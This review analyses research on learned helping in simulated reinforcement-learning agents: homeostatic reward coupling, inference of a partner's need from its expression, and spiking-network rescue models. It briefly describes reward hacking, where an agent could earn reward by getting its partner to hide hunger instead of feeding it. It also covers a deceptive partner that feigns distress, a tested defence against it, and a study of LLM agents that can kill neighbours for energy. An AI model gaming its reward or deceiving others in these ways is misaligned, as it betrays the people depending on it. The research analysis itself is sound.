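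These agents need one another's company, although no term in their regulation represents another agent's welfare. However, all three kinds have this need, so the difference in lifespan comes from the adjustments and is not evidence of what the need itself does. The agents also cannot give each other food. Nor does a need for company guarantee kindness. A stressed agent may attack a partner instead of grooming it, and under Khan's rules an attack counts as touch, so it also raises the attacker's Socialness.

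Giving the Possessor a need for company would not necessarily make it feed the Partner. In the food-sharing test, the episode ends when the Partner dies, so the Possessor's drive would stop changing before it had spent any time alone. The need would give it a reason to keep the Partner alive only if the episode continued after the Partner's death, or if a hungry Partner were worse company than a fed one.

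### Partners that can respond

The simulated Partner cannot repay the Possessor. When partners can respond, though, agents with purely selfish rewards sometimes learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

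Each game lasted 100 rounds, and each learner tried to maximise only its own reward. Learners played half their games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. They had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from the opponent's moves. Under these conditions, the learners came to cooperate with each other with both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried.

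Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation back to training against varied opponents, which teaches an agent to adapt within a game to whatever strategy it meets. Another learner can exploit such an agent by making cooperation its best response and then taking more than an equal share. When two learners do this to each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Earlier in the same line of work, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) obtained cooperation between selfish agents with an algorithm that explicitly accounts for the other agent's learning.

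In a study by Weis and colleagues, information about the partner helped produce cooperation among learners whose reward gave no weight to the partner's, but the kind of information mattered. When the learners were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, they no longer had to adapt during play and ended up defecting. They also defected when they trained only against another learner and never against the fixed strategies.

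Selfish cooperation therefore depends on fairly specific conditions, and in many environments it does not appear. In *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of games in which individual and group interests conflict, agents needed some exchange of reward to reach good outcomes in every game. This is better evidence for Yoshida and Man's conclusion than the food-sharing test, because the other agents in these games can act and selfish learners still did poorly. But the Prisoner's Dilemma result is a counterexample to the claim that prosocial behaviour always requires concern for the partner, at least if prosocial behaviour includes cooperating for one's own benefit. The food-sharing test could not have produced such a counterexample. The last of Yoshida and Man's three environments might, because both agents can carry food and either may need rescuing, so help could be repaid.

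## Agents that must fetch and carry food

In the food-sharing test, a meal appears in front of the Possessor at every step, and the Possessor can hand it over with a single action. To test whether their first result would generalise, Yoshida and Man added two tasks in the same 2024 paper in which an agent has to collect food and carry it to its partner. These tasks are also harder to pass by luck, because an agent that acts at random no longer keeps its partner alive.

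| | Food-sharing test | Grid | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that act | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actions available | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Energy lost per step | Random fall from High to Low | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Energy from a meal | Sets level to High | 0.1 | 0.3 (2024 text) or 0.1 (2025 text) |
| Units in each of the network's two hidden layers | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Adjustable weights in the network (estimate) | 2,300 | 9,000 | 35,000 |
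| Training steps | 25,000 | 1 million | 20 million |

The weight counts were calculated from the layer sizes that Yoshida and Man list. All three networks are very small by current standards. Yoshida and Man again used PPO with a discount factor of 0.99 and trained 20 times per condition.

### The five-position grid

The grid is a row of five positions, with the Partner trapped at the left end and food at the right end. The Possessor can move LEFT or RIGHT, GET food at the right end, EAT food it holds, or PASS it to the Partner at the left end. An impossible action, such as trying to GET food anywhere but the right end, uses a step and does nothing. In every condition, the Possessor observes its position, its own energy and whether it is holding food.

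Energy is now continuous, and the drive is still squared with a setpoint of 0, as in the earlier worked examples. The reward scale β is 100. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so an agent can die from too much food as well as too little.

A meal of 0.1 replaces what an agent burns in about 33 steps. A delivery takes ten steps: GET, four moves left, PASS and four moves back. Feeding itself takes the Possessor two more, so it could keep both agents supplied in 12 of every 33 steps and be idle for the rest. The Possessor therefore loses almost nothing by helping in the grid, whereas in the food-sharing test it gave up a meal each time it fed the Partner. Without coupling, it still has no reason to make the trip. Almost any positive coupling weight makes helping worthwhile in principle, although a very small one would give the learning algorithm only a weak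 signal.

However, an indifferent Possessor would not keep the Partner alive. If it chose among its five actions with equal probability, it would eat 88 of every 89 meals it collected, usually far from the left end. It would deliver food about once in 3,600 steps, and a Partner that began at its setpoint would starve after about 334. (These figures come from treating the Possessor's movements as a random walk; Yoshida and Man do not give them.) The coupled Possessors therefore had to discover a sequence of at least six correct actions that brings no reward until the last, so a long episode is much better evidence of helping in the grid than in the food-sharing test.

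Episodes became long in the two coupled conditions. The Possessor did not learn to help with observation alone or with neither coupling nor observation, and those episodes stayed short. The paper shows durations only in charts, but in the later grid runs with inferred states, observation-only pairs lasted roughly 300 to 370 steps on average, about as long as an unfed Partner would take to starve.

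### Too much food

Coupling alone kept the pair alive, but the Partner's drive varied widely. Yoshida and Man suggest that the Possessor fed the Partner indiscriminately because it could not observe the Partner's energy. They plotted the Partner's energy at each meal to compare this condition with the full one.

Surplus food can do harm in the grid, unlike in the food-sharing test, because the setpoint lies in the middle of the range and a meal can push energy past it. Feeding a Partner whose energy is at +0.3 raises its drive by 0.07, which at w = 0.5 lowers the coupled Possessor's reward by 3.5 points. A Possessor that only made deliveries would push a Partner's energy from the setpoint to above +1 in about 150 steps, less than half the time the Partner would take to starve.

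The Possessor can avoid this without observing the Partner's energy. The Partner loses energy at a fixed rate, so a meal about every 33 steps would hold it nearly steady. The Possessor could also time deliveries by its own hunger, giving the Partner one meal for each one it eats. But neither rule corrects errors. If the Partner starts 0.4 above the Possessor, it will stay about 0.4 above under the one-for-one rule. If the Possessor delivers a meal every 30 steps, slightly too often, the surplus builds up until it kills the Partner after about 3,000 steps.

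Errors of this kind may account for some of the spread. The chart shows each agent's drive averaged over 1,000 steps, so the variation could reflect differences between trained Possessors as well as swings within a run. Some Possessors may have learned to feed the Partner at a suitable rate, while others left it constantly hungry or overfed.

In the full condition, the Possessor can wait until the Partner's energy falls below −0.05, where a meal starts to lower the Partner's drive, and can make up for earlier mistakes. Observation therefore benefits the Partner here, although it did not in the food-sharing test.

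### The field, where either agent may need rescue

In the second task, both agents move around a continuous two-dimensional field. Each can collect food, eat it, carry it, and give it to the other when the two are close enough. The roles of Possessor and Partner are not fixed.

An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food. Its energy can fall that low through ordinary hunger or by accident. While both agents can move, each has a 0.0005 probability per step of an accident that sets its energy to −0.7 and strands it. A stranded agent loses 0.001 energy per step, so it has 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends.

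Under these rules, two agents that fed themselves perfectly but never helped each other would go about 1,000 steps on average before one had an accident, and the episode would end 300 steps later. An average well above 1,300 steps would therefore require rescues.

The results had the same pattern as in the grid. Episodes were short without coupling, with or without observation, and longer in both coupled conditions. Yoshida and Man also illustrate one rescue from the coupling-only condition. One agent is stranded with little energy. The other collects a food pellet and brings it back, and the stranded agent's energy rises and it starts to move again. They do not report how often agents rescued each other or how many attempts failed.

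The example is odd because it comes from the coupling-only condition, in which the red agent does not receive the blue agent's energy as an input. The network's other inputs may explain it. In every condition they include a flag for whether an agent can move, but neither paper says whether the flag describes the agent itself or its partner. If it describes the partner, agents in both the coupling-only and none conditions could detect when their partner was stranded. The four conditions would then differ less in the information agents receive than their names suggest. If the flag describes the agent itself, the red agent may have been bringing food without detecting that the blue agent needed it.

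The size of a meal is also uncertain. The 2024 text gives 0.3 for the field. In the 2025 version, Yoshida and Man give 0.1, the same as in the grid, although they illustrate the same rescue and do not mention a change. The difference matters because an agent is alive but stranded between −1 and −0.7, a range of 0.3. A meal of 0.3 therefore frees any agent that is still alive, but a meal of 0.1 does so only if the meal arrives within about 100 steps of the agent being stranded. After that, a rescuer has to make two or three trips. Even a prompt rescue with the smaller meal gives the agent only about 100 steps to find its own food before it is stranded again.

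### Whether a rescue could be repaid

The field seems a much better test of observation alone than the first two tasks, because the Partner in those tasks could not repay the Possessor. In the field, an agent that rescues its partner might later be stranded and need its partner's help. If observation-only agents still let each other die, that would seem to be evidence against self-interest as a route to helping.

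The accident rule and the reward together remove most of an uncoupled agent's reason to help. Suppose agent A is uncoupled and well fed, and agent B is stranded. If A does nothing, B dies within 300 steps and the episode ends. Under drive-reduction reward, a well-fed agent loses nothing when that happens. A is also safe in the meantime, because accidents happen only while both agents can move. If A brings food instead, B recovers, and A is again at risk of an accident that would raise its drive from near zero to 0.49. B might then help A, but A would not have had the accident if it had let B die.

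A selfish agent therefore does slightly better by not rescuing its partner, even if the partner is certain to rescue it in return. As before, this assumes that training counts no reward after a death. The field is still a harder test than the others in one respect, because the coupled agents had to learn rescue while both of them were moving. But Yoshida and Man did not give self-interested agents a situation in which they would do better by rescuing each other, so the failure of the observation-only agents is little evidence of whether such agents could learn mutual rescue.

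A small change would create that situation. The survivor could continue alone after its partner's death and remain liable to accidents, the first of which would be fatal. Keeping the partner alive would therefore protect an agent against its own future accidents. An agent waits 2,000 steps on average for its own accident, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit that arrives at the next accident is worth only about 5% of the same benefit now. That might be enough, because a well-fed agent loses very little by carrying a meal, but a discount factor closer to 1 would make the test fairer.

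### Two agents and one need

In the field, both agents run the same network and learn from each other's experience, a common technique for speeding up training. Each agent's partner therefore always has the same policy and coupling, so a coupled agent never meets one that takes food and gives nothing back. The experiments do not show whether agents would still help if each had its own network, or if only some were coupled.

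Yoshida and Man give a coupling weight of 0.5 for the food-sharing test and no other value for the grid or the field. In the grid, the choice may not matter much, since helping takes so little effort. In the field, a rescuer risks a new accident, so there should be some weight below which it does better to leave its partner stranded, but Yoshida and Man did not look for this threshold.

An agent with three partners, each weighted at 0.5, would give their combined need one and a half times the weight of its own, and an agent with many hungry partners might neglect itself. An experimenter would have to decide whether to divide a fixed total weight among the partners or give each one the full weight. The agent would also have to choose whom to feed first. The squared drive favours feeding the neediest partner, provided the agent can tell which one that is.

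A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found one other test of homeostatic coupling, by Sanyal, which also has one actor, one partner and one need. The search found no tests with a larger group, several needs or agents built on language models, but it covered larger groups and language models only lightly.

Other simulations each have some of these features. *EVAAA*, a three-dimensional survival world that Sungwoo Lee and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, comes closest in the number of needs. An agent in it must keep its satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage within bounds, and its reward comes from those internal states. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release about the project, the test tasks include choosing the resource that meets the more urgent need and weighing a resource against the risk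 of injury. None of these tasks involves a partner to feed.

Helping would be harder if the partner had several conflicting needs instead of a single energy store. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a lone agent on a six-by-six grid can die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen. Drinking relieves its thirst but submerges it, so it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it recovers only one level per step on land. A coupled helper whose partner had needs like these could not rely on giving more of everything. It would have to know which need was pressing, so coupling without observation would probably work much less well than it did in the grid with a single energy store.

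Among simulations with many agents, *AIvilization v0* (2026) gives each agent its own energy, satiety and health, and working uses up energy and satiety. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is closer to food sharing. Its language-model agents gather energy on a grid and can give some to a neighbour or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gives each agent its energy level and the rules but no instruction to survive. It is not obvious how to couple two such agents, because an agent that acts on a prompt has no drive-reduction reward to which an experimenter could add a partner's drive. The experimenter would have to train the model on such a reward or describe the partner's need in the prompt, and the second option would be closer to the observation-only condition.

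## Inferring a partner's need from its outward expression, 2025

In the experiments described so far, the simulator gave each coupled or observing agent its partner's exact energy, either as an input or as part of the reward. Animals can't directly observe one another's internal states. In their 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man suggested inferring a partner's state from its emotional behaviour as a possible next step. They reported a first attempt in the longer version of June 2025, which they published that October at ALife 2025, an artificial life conference in Kyoto. In this experiment, the Possessor must estimate the Partner's energy from five numbers that the Partner displays.

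Yoshida and Man tried this in the food-sharing test and in the grid, where the Possessor carries food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. They did not try it in the field.

### From energy to expression and back

Each agent has an encoder, a small neural network that passes its energy level through a layer of 20 units and outputs five numbers. Yoshida and Man call these numbers an emotional expression, though none of them stands for anything like a frown or a cry. Both agents can observe the expression. The encoder's weights are random, fixed throughout training, and the same in both agents, so a given energy level always produces the same expression.

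To work backwards from expression to energy, the Possessor trains a second network, the self-decoder, which has five inputs, 20 hidden units and one output. The training uses only the Possessor's own data. At every step the Possessor has both its own energy and the expression that this energy produced, so it can check the decoder's estimate against the right answer. Training adjusts the decoder's weights θ to reduce the average squared error

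J(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ (dec_θ(vₙ) − eₙ)²

where vₙ is one of the Possessor's expressions, eₙ is the energy behind it, and N is the number of examples in the batch. The examples come from the same steps that PPO uses to train the policy, so the Possessor learns to decode and to act at the same time.

The Possessor then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression. Because both agents have the same encoder, a Partner at −0.5 displays exactly what the Possessor would display at −0.5, so the decoder is as accurate for the Partner as it is for the Possessor. In the coupled conditions, the Possessor squares the estimate to get the Partner's drive and adds this to its own drive with the usual weight of 0.5. If the decoder estimated that Partner's state as −0.45, the estimated drive would be about 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the Possessor would underestimate the Partner's need by about a fifth.

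In the observation-only and full conditions, the policy also needs input about the Partner, which Yoshida and Man supplied in two ways. With type A input, the policy receives the five raw numbers and has to learn what they imply. With type B input, it receives a single estimate of the Partner's energy, which the decoder computes from those numbers. In the coupling-only condition, the policy receives neither input, and the estimate affects only the reward.

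With this arrangement, a coupled Possessor can compute its reward from what it can observe. It learns only to estimate the Partner's need; the motive to relieve that need is built in, as before. Yoshida and Man's statement that "empathy can be learned" therefore applies only to the estimate.

The inference is about as easy as it could be. Only one quantity is hidden, and the five numbers that depend on it are noiseless and always visible. The Partner cannot hide or exaggerate its hunger. With a perfect decoder, the setup would be equivalent to that of the earlier experiments.

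The decoder learns only from energy levels that the Possessor itself has experienced. Early in training, a Possessor probably goes hungry often enough to supply examples of severe hunger. Once it has learned to stay near its setpoint, new such examples become rare, so the decoder's estimates could be worst for a Partner close to starvation. Yoshida and Man give no figure for the decoder's error, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

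### Survival in the grid

With trained decoders, coupled Possessors learned to help in both tasks and observation-only Possessors did not, as in the earlier runs. For the grid, Yoshida and Man also report the average number of steps that both agents stayed alive after training, shown in the table with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. The table includes runs in which they left the decoder at its random starting weights.

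| Condition | What the policy receives about the Partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-only | Raw expression (type A) | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observation-only | Decoded energy (type B) | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling-only | Nothing | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full | Raw expression (type A) | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full | Decoded energy (type B) | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

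An unfed Partner that starts at its setpoint starves after about 333 steps. The observation-only averages all lie within 40 steps of that figure. A single meal would keep the Partner alive for another 33 steps, so these Possessors delivered food rarely if at all. (An average below 333 is possible if some Partners start below their setpoint or some Possessors die first.)

The two type A results in the observation-only condition, 356 and 368, in effect come from running the same experiment twice. The policy receives the raw expression and the reward ignores the Partner, so the decoder does not affect what the Possessor learns. The difference between the results gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance when nobody gets help.

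In the full condition with type B input and a trained decoder, the pair lasted 2,812 steps on average, more than eight times as long as an unfed Partner would survive. A Partner that started at its setpoint would need at least 74 meals to live that long, which is good evidence that the Possessor learned the delivery route and kept using it. The paper shows the comparable runs with the true state only in a chart, so it is harder to tell how much having to estimate the Partner's energy reduced the Possessor's survival.

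Yoshida and Man conclude that training the decoder promoted helping. The evidence is strong in the full condition, where the intervals with and without training do not overlap for either type of input. It is weak in the coupling-only condition, where the intervals run from 1,589 to 2,705 steps with training and from 833 to 2,423 without, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

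In the full condition with type A input, the policy receives the same accurate information whether or not the decoder has been trained, and only the reward changes. Survival still fell from 2,625 steps with a trained decoder to 1,125 with an untrained one. Survival was no worse, at 1,182 steps, with type B input, which passes the untrained decoder's output to the policy as well. A bad decoder therefore seems to do harm mainly through the reward, because the Possessor is rewarded for reducing a distorted measure of the Partner's need. With a trained decoder, the two types of input did about equally well, so the policy network had little trouble interpreting the raw expression by itself.

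### Help with an untrained decoder

Coupled pairs with an untrained decoder, which had never learned what any expression means, still lived three to five times as long as an unfed Partner. Yoshida and Man did not expect this. They saw no such effect in the food-sharing test and suggest that it may arise because energy in the grid is continuous. They leave the question to further experiments.

Working out what an untrained decoder computes takes their suggestion further. Its weights are random but fixed, so each of the Partner's energy levels still produces one estimate. Both networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. If the layers add no constant offsets, the decoder's output is proportional to the Partner's distance from its setpoint, with one factor for energies above the setpoint and another for energies below. The squared estimate is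 therefore zero at the setpoint and rises on either side, as the true drive does, so the Possessor earns reward for feeding a hungry Partner, though the amount is wrong.

Suppose the factor for hungry Partners is 0.3. A Partner at −0.5 then appears to be 0.15 from its setpoint, and its estimated drive is 9% of its true drive. This has the same effect as lowering the coupling weight from 0.5 to 0.045. Deliveries in the grid reduce the helper's own reward so little that they are worthwhile even at this weight, although the learning algorithm may fail to learn from such a small reward.

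Many networks have constant offsets, but the paper does not state whether these do or what their initial values are. With random offsets, the estimated drive could have its lowest point anywhere, or it could only rise or only fall across the whole range. Some Possessors would then keep the Partner at a wrong but survivable level, while others would earn reward by letting it starve or by overfeeding it.

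Either version predicts that the outcome depends on the random draw, with some pairs surviving for a long time and others getting no help. The confidence intervals fit this prediction. If Yoshida and Man calculated them in the usual way, the interval of ±802 around 1,125 implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps between runs. Since no episode can last less than zero steps, a spread that wide requires at least one pair that lasted more than 3,600 steps, well above the average for trained decoders. Sixteen pairs that lasted 330 steps and four that lasted 4,300 would give nearly the same result, about 1,124 ± 760. The untrained decoder therefore probably worked very well in a few runs and failed in most, rather than producing mediocre helping in all of them.

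The food-sharing test has only two energy levels, High and Low, so the result depends heavily on how the decoder ranks them. A random decoder may well give the hungry Partner the lower drive, but that should happen in only some of the runs, so it does not fully explain why the effect was absent. Helping also requires a larger sacrifice in this test than in the grid, which could explain more. If a random decoder shrank the weight to 0.045, the weight would fall below the food-sharing test's one-step threshold of 0.1. It would still exceed the longer-run threshold of about 0.011, but the advantage of helping would be small and hard to learn in 25,000 steps.

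Separating these explanations would take a few small experiments:

- Before any training, plot each random decoder's estimated drive against the Partner's real energy, then check whether the pairs that survive are those whose curve falls as a hungry Partner gets food.
- Give the food-sharing test continuous energy while keeping the cost of a pass, or give the grid two energy levels while keeping deliveries cheap. If the number of levels is what matters, the effect should move with it.
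- Feed the decoder the expression of some unrelated agent. The effect should vanish if it depends on a distorted signal that still follows the Partner. Sanyal did something similar in a hand-built agent and found that a wrong partner signal abolished helping.

The coupled Possessors in the earlier runs helped without a decoder, and some with an untrained, useless decoder apparently helped too. These results also bear on the paper's stronger claim that a self-decoder is "a crucial factor" in acquiring prosocial behaviour. A trained decoder makes helping more reliable when the Partner's state is hidden, but other sources can also produce a reward that falls when the Partner goes hungry.

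### A partner that expresses need differently

The method depends on the two agents having the same encoder. Yoshida and Man defend this as a simplified version of what holds within a species, whose members display internal states through similar bodily mechanisms. They cite research on facial expressions in mice and monkeys, and compare their decoder with mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. (Some of the rescue simulations with spiking neural networks also train empathy through a mirror mechanism.)

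The experiments did not include a Partner built differently from the Possessor. The table gives predicted outcomes for some simple cases, assuming that the decoder has learned the Possessor's own expressions perfectly and that the Possessor trains in the grid with the unusual Partner from the start.

| How the Partner differs | Estimate when its true energy is e | Likely result of coupling |
|---|---|---|
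| It looks better fed than it is, by 0.4 | e + 0.4 | The Possessor keeps it at about −0.4, alive but hungry |
| It displays only half its deviation | e/2 | The Possessor keeps it near 0, but its need counts a quarter as much |
| It displays hunger as the Possessor displays fullness | −e | The Possessor keeps it near 0 |
| Its setpoint is +0.3 instead of 0 | e | The Possessor keeps it near 0, always 0.3 short of its own ideal |
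| It has an unrelated random encoder | Some arbitrary function of e | Unpredictable, as with an untrained decoder |

The Partner with the reversed expression does surprisingly well. When its energy is −0.5, the Possessor estimates +0.5, but the squared drive is 0.25 in both cases. When a meal raises its energy to −0.4, the estimate drops to +0.4 and the estimated drive falls by the correct amount. The Possessor therefore earns the right reward for feeding it, even though it has mistaken starvation for overeating. This works only if the Possessor learns its policy with that Partner. A Possessor in the full condition that trained with an ordinary Partner and then met the reversed one would withhold food when the Partner needed it.

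When the Partner has a different setpoint, the decoder estimates the Partner's energy correctly, but the Possessor compares that energy with its own setpoint, so a better decoder would not help. To feed this Partner properly, the Possessor would have to learn the Partner's setpoint as well as its current energy.

Tying an agent's reward to its partner's expression carries a further risk. The Possessor's reward rises when the Partner *appears* less hungry. This does no harm in these simulations, because only food can change the Partner's expression. But if the Possessor could change the expression another way, such as by teaching the Partner to hide its hunger, it would earn the same reward as it would for feeding the Partner.

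These problems matter for the proposal that inspired the simulations, which was partly about machines caring for people. A robot that displayed its battery level on five indicator lights could learn to read those lights perfectly and still fail to recognize a hungry person.

Using oneself as a model of others is an older idea in reinforcement learning, and it does not by itself favour helping. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that uses its own policy to predict another player's actions and so infer that player's hidden goal. The inference improved the agent's play in both cooperative and adversarial games.

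Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, apply the same idea to avoiding harm. Their agent estimates how much it would value its situation if it and another agent swapped places, and gives that value some weight in its decisions. In one task, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can harm the other in a collision. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's position harmed it less often but took longer to learn to survive. The robot treated a collision as bad for the cat because a collision was bad for the robot. The assumption was correct in that environment, but the robot never learned anything about what cats value.

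Bussmann and colleagues argue that this should work when agents have similar rewards. Physical harm is probably bad for most agents with bodies, they say, but many other rewards are specific to one agent or one task. Hunger lies in between, because every animal needs energy, but how much it needs and how it shows hunger vary a good deal.

A more recent method allows for some difference between the two agents. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, trained one agent to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid and used its network as the starting point for modelling another agent, which had learned to reach the lower-left edge. The system observed the second agent alongside a randomly moving decoy and had to work out a policy from these observations alone. After 35 episodes of an imitation test, its score was far better than a random walk and approached that of the agent it was modelling.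 Unlike Yoshida and Man's identical pair, the two agents had different goals, but they shared the same architecture. Kuhn and colleagues write that it "remains untested" how performance degrades as the two diverge further.

Their system can revise its first guess because it trains on the other agent's behaviour and is only penalised for moving too far from its own weights. Yoshida and Man's decoder never trains on the Partner. If a Partner that the decoder rates as well fed starves to death, the decoder does not change, and the Possessor will misjudge the next such Partner in the same way. Training the decoder on those deaths as well could let the Possessor learn that its Partner is built differently.

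## Rescue simulations with spiking neural networks, 2022 to 2025

Three years before Yoshida and Man published their decoder, Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing trained an agent to recognise another's distress by learning from its own. In the group's simulations, agents help by rescuing others from danger instead of providing food. Most of the simulations use spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Neither Yoshida nor Man took part, so this work could in principle provide independent evidence on whether an agent helps only when another's distress enters its reward.

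### Shared pain and a switch

Feng, Zeng and Lu described an early version in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (2022). Their agent moves around a grid that contains a dangerous object. Hitting the object damages the agent's controls, so that a command to go right moves it left. The agent predicts its next position at every step, and its pain is the squared error of that prediction:

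FE = Σ (predicted coordinate − actual coordinate)²

FE stands for free energy, a term from a theory in which the brain minimises the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. In the simulation, any error above zero counts as the same amount of pain. In one run, the agent hit the object at step 19 and stayed in pain until it reached a safe zone at step 82. This pain signals damage and is not a homeostatic state like energy. It does not build up over time and cannot kill the agent.

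An agent in pain turns red and can see its own colour. Its network has 40 neurons for emotion, 50 for motor output and 40 for perception. Pain makes some emotion neurons fire, which trigger the motor neurons that turn the agent red. About 200 milliseconds later, the perception neurons for red fire while the motor neurons are still active. The learning rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, so the connections from the perception neurons for red to these motor neurons grow stronger. After 100 rounds, the sight of another red agent activates the motor neurons and, through them, the observer's own pain neurons.

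The spiking agent would not recognise pain in a partner that turned blue when hurt. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder works on a similar principle and has the same weakness. The spiking network also contains neurons that fire when the agent itself is in pain but not when it sees another in pain. Because of these neurons, the observer shares the pain signal without turning red.

Feng and colleagues based the rescue task on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. Agent A is in the safe zone with a switch. Agent B is on the other side of a wall, where it is exposed to the dangerous object and cannot escape on its own. When B is hurt, A's pain neurons fire too. If A happens to touch the switch, a passage opens, B escapes and recovers, and A's shared pain stops. This relief acts as a reward, and A learns the shortest route to the switch.

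A has nothing else to do, so the only drawback of helping is the walk. Feng and colleagues did not test an agent that could see B's colour but did not share B's pain, and they report no success rate. Their result shows that relief of shared pain can serve as the reward for learning a rescue, but not whether A would have learned it without that reward.

Another of the group's models helps without any such reward. In *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a bystander has a network that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to have a collision. If so, the bystander stops the pedestrian and loses 10 points from its starting score of 50. The designers wrote this response in as a fixed rule, so the bystander does not learn it. An accurate prediction of another's danger is therefore enough to produce helping if the designer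 specifies the response, but such a simulation cannot show how an agent would acquire a motive to help.

### Distress in the reward function

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*, gave the helper its own task, which competes with the rescue. This account follows the revised version of November 2025. Agent A loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching its own goal. Agent B wanders through a danger zone and turns red when it gets into trouble. A can relieve B's distress by going to a different square, which usually lengthens A's trip.

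A again learns to associate its own distress with turning red. When it then sees B turn red, its emotion neurons fire and suppress a group of simulated dopamine neurons. The change in their firing supplies the second term of the reward:

R_moral = R_self-task + DA

DA = 30 · δ(t), where δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 · δ(t)

S is the current firing rate of the dopamine neurons, and P is the rate the agent has come to expect. When B gets into trouble, S falls below P and A receives a penalty. When A rescues B, S rises above P and A receives a reward. The factor of 30 acts as a coupling weight. Zhao and colleagues made the empathic term large because they wanted the agent to treat helping as a duty.

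This reward behaves much like drive reduction. P moves a fifth of the way towards S at each step, so the penalty for a partner that stays in distress shrinks by 20% per step and is down to about a tenth after ten steps. Drive-reduction reward also falls to zero when the drive stops changing. The similarity extends to the total over a run, a point that Zhao and colleagues do not make. Since 0.2 · δ(t) is the change in P,

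Σ δ(t) = (P_end − P_start) / 0.2

The sum depends only on where P starts and ends, however long the partner was in distress in between. Undiscounted drive reduction has the same loophole. The loophole may matter less here, because the learning rule strengthens or weakens recently active connections according to the reward that follows, rather than maximising a long-run total.

A's policy also receives B's distress as an input. The input is −1 if A's emotion neurons for distress are firing and 0 otherwise. With empathy switched on, A therefore corresponds to an agent in the full condition of the food-sharing test.

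### Setting the level of empathy with inhibitory neurons

Zhao and colleagues varied the level of empathy by attaching inhibitory connections to some of the emotion neurons. The more neurons they inhibited, the less the group fired when B was in distress. They report the level as the firing rate of the distress neurons, from 0% to 100%.

Once training had settled, the agent at 95% rescued B in every episode. The agent at 70% did so in five to nine of every ten episodes, the agent at 45% in three to six, and the agent at 10% in none. Agents at 80% or more helped B almost regardless of distance. Those in the middle range mostly helped when B's rescue square was close, as one would expect if they weighed the reward for relief against the extra steps.

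The food-sharing test has no sweep like this one. Zhao and colleagues define "altruistic preference" as DA / (DA + R_self-task) and found that helping began once it exceeded 0.473. If R_self-task is the 10 points for reaching the goal, relief had to be worth about 9 points before A would help.

That threshold is high for some of the detours. In one example, an agent without empathy is two squares from the rescue square and four from its own goal. Unless walls are in the way, going by the rescue square adds at most four steps, so an agent that maximised its total reward would help for anything over 4 points. The learning rule may explain part of the difference. The threshold applies only to this combination of rule, grid and rewards and is not a general minimum level of empathy for helping.

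Zhao and colleagues also report that altruistic preference rises with the level of empathy, and compare this to a human study in which people with higher empathy scores gave more weight to others' interests. In the model, this correlation follows from the definition of altruistic preference, because more firing in the emotion neurons produces a larger DA, which raises the ratio whether or not the agent helps anyone. Rescue counts are better evidence that behaviour changed.

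The sweep has no clean observation-only condition. At 0%, which is the none condition, the emotion neurons are silent, so A loses both the input that reveals B's distress and the reward for relieving it. The agents at 10%, which never helped, may come closer. If even weak firing sets the input to −1, they received the same information about B as the agents at 95% but very little reward for acting on it. The paper does not specify how much firing is needed, so this reading is uncertain.

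Inhibition also differs from lowering the coupling weight w, which leaves an agent's response to its own hunger intact. Zhao and colleagues inhibit the same neurons that register the agent's own distress, so a less empathic agent should also respond less to danger to itself. The rescue task cannot test this, because only B is in danger while A chooses what to do.

### Partners that feign distress

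An agent whose reward depends on how its partner looks can be deceived. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a version of B that sometimes turned red in safe places, with a deception probability of 50%. This B also kept wandering back into danger after each rescue. A had an empathy level of 95%. The table covers ten trials of up to 100 steps each.

| | Average cost to A per trial | Rescues from real danger | Responses to feigned distress | Trials in which A reached its own goal |
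|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partner | −12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Deceptive partner | −60.9 | 124 | 63 | 4 |
| Deceptive partner, A checks the surroundings | −10.8 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

A wasted about a third of its responses to the deceptive partner, and in six trials it never reached its own goal. The genuine rescues were also a burden because B needed so many. The reward doesn't limit how much A should sacrifice for one partner, and A is rewarded again each time it provides relief.

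The defence made A consider B's surroundings as well as B's colour. A shared B's distress only if a place like B's would have distressed A too. This ended the wasted rescues, but genuine rescues also fell from 124 to 12, mainly because a trial ends when A reaches its own goal, and A now did so quickly.

In this test, information about the partner improved helping by an agent that already had a reason to help. Zhao and colleagues caution that the deception was crude. A partner that feigned distress next to a real hazard would probably still fool A, and an honest partner hurt by something A had never experienced might get no help.

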